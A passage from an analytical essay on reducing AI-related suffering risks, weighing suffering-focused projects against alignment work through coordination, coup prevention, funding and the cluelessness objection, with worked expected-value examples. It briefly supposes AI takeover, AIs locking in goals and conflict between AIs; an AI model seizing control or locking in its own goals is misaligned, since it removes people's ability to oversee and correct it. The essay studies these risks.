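Better coordination between AI companies might help in this way. Companies racing each other have little reason to pay for safety measures that prevent rare disasters but do not make their products more useful. Slower, more cooperative development could make a takeover less likely. It could also reduce the danger of war between AIs, because companies that train their AIs separately may give them incompatible ways of bargaining. DiGiovanni also recommends protecting AI systems from hackers and strengthening checks on power inside the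 companies, which would make it harder for a malevolent person to take control.

Forethought, which studies some of these problems, sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to continue its work on preventing coups that use AI, investigate areas such as digital rights and space governance, and build the field. Preventing coups might keep a sadist from gaining control of obedient AI, and digital rights might protect artificial workers. Rules for settling space could give people time to reflect before distant colonies become impossible to coordinate.

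Forethought's appeal is almost ten times the size of the Center on Long-Term Risk's, although the amounts received may differ. Reducing s-risks is not Forethought's stated purpose, so its work is not strictly suffering-focused. But the size of its appeal suggests that counting only the charities devoted to s-risks would exaggerate how neglected the problem is.

### Can anyone predict even the direction of the effect?

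A more basic objection is that nobody can predict how today's actions will affect the very distant future, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. A project might reduce suffering for a century and then increase it for a million years, for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

DiGiovanni's answer is to look for near-term decisions that would have permanent effects. If an AI will soon lock in its goals, people can try to make safer goals more likely without predicting the next million years in detail. This makes the problem smaller, but they still have to know which goals are safer and how to make an AI adopt them.

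People could also leave the problem to later generations, who will know more, and help them prepare by writing down what is known about s-risks and encouraging cooperation. This plan is sensible if there is plenty of time, but if powerful AI arrives soon, later generations may have no chance to use what they know.

Many actions that seem helpful could also do harm. Persuading people to care about more kinds of minds might protect those minds, or it might lead a future civilization to create vast numbers of them, some of them miserable. Campaigning for suffering-focused ethics might provoke a countercampaign or inspire someone to try to prevent suffering by reckless means. Discouraging space settlement might prevent humans from causing suffering on other planets, but might also leave those planets to less compassionate aliens.

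Part of the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which its researchers call strategic readiness, is to find out when it would be safe to act on their research. They have studied how promoting safe Pareto improvements could undermine them, and they are developing ways to judge whether an intervention might make matters worse. Much of this research is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

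Uncertainty about whether a project would reduce or increase suffering can matter more than the size of its effect. Suppose a suffering-focused project would change the suffering under AI rule by 5%, with a 60% chance of reducing it and a 40% chance of increasing it. The expected reduction is 1%, the value of *c* at which the suffering-focused project was five times as good as the original alignment project. If the chance of reducing suffering were only 51%, the expected reduction would be 0.1%, and the alignment project would be twice as good as the suffering-focused one.

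The cluelessness objection also applies to alignment work. That work could turn out to be harmful if human rule would be worse than AI rule, or if it made near misses slightly more likely. Cluelessness is therefore not a general reason to prefer alignment work over suffering-focused work, though it is a reason to prefer projects whose effects people can check early.

It also makes research into the direction of these effects more valuable. Suppose researchers could find out in advance whether the project would help, and cancelled it if not. With a 60% chance of success, it would avert 0.09 units of suffering in expectation instead of 0.03. With a 51% chance, it would avert about 0.077 instead of 0.003, roughly 25 times as much. Real research will be less reliable than this, and it will be useful only if it produces an answer before someone has to decide whether to go ahead with the project.
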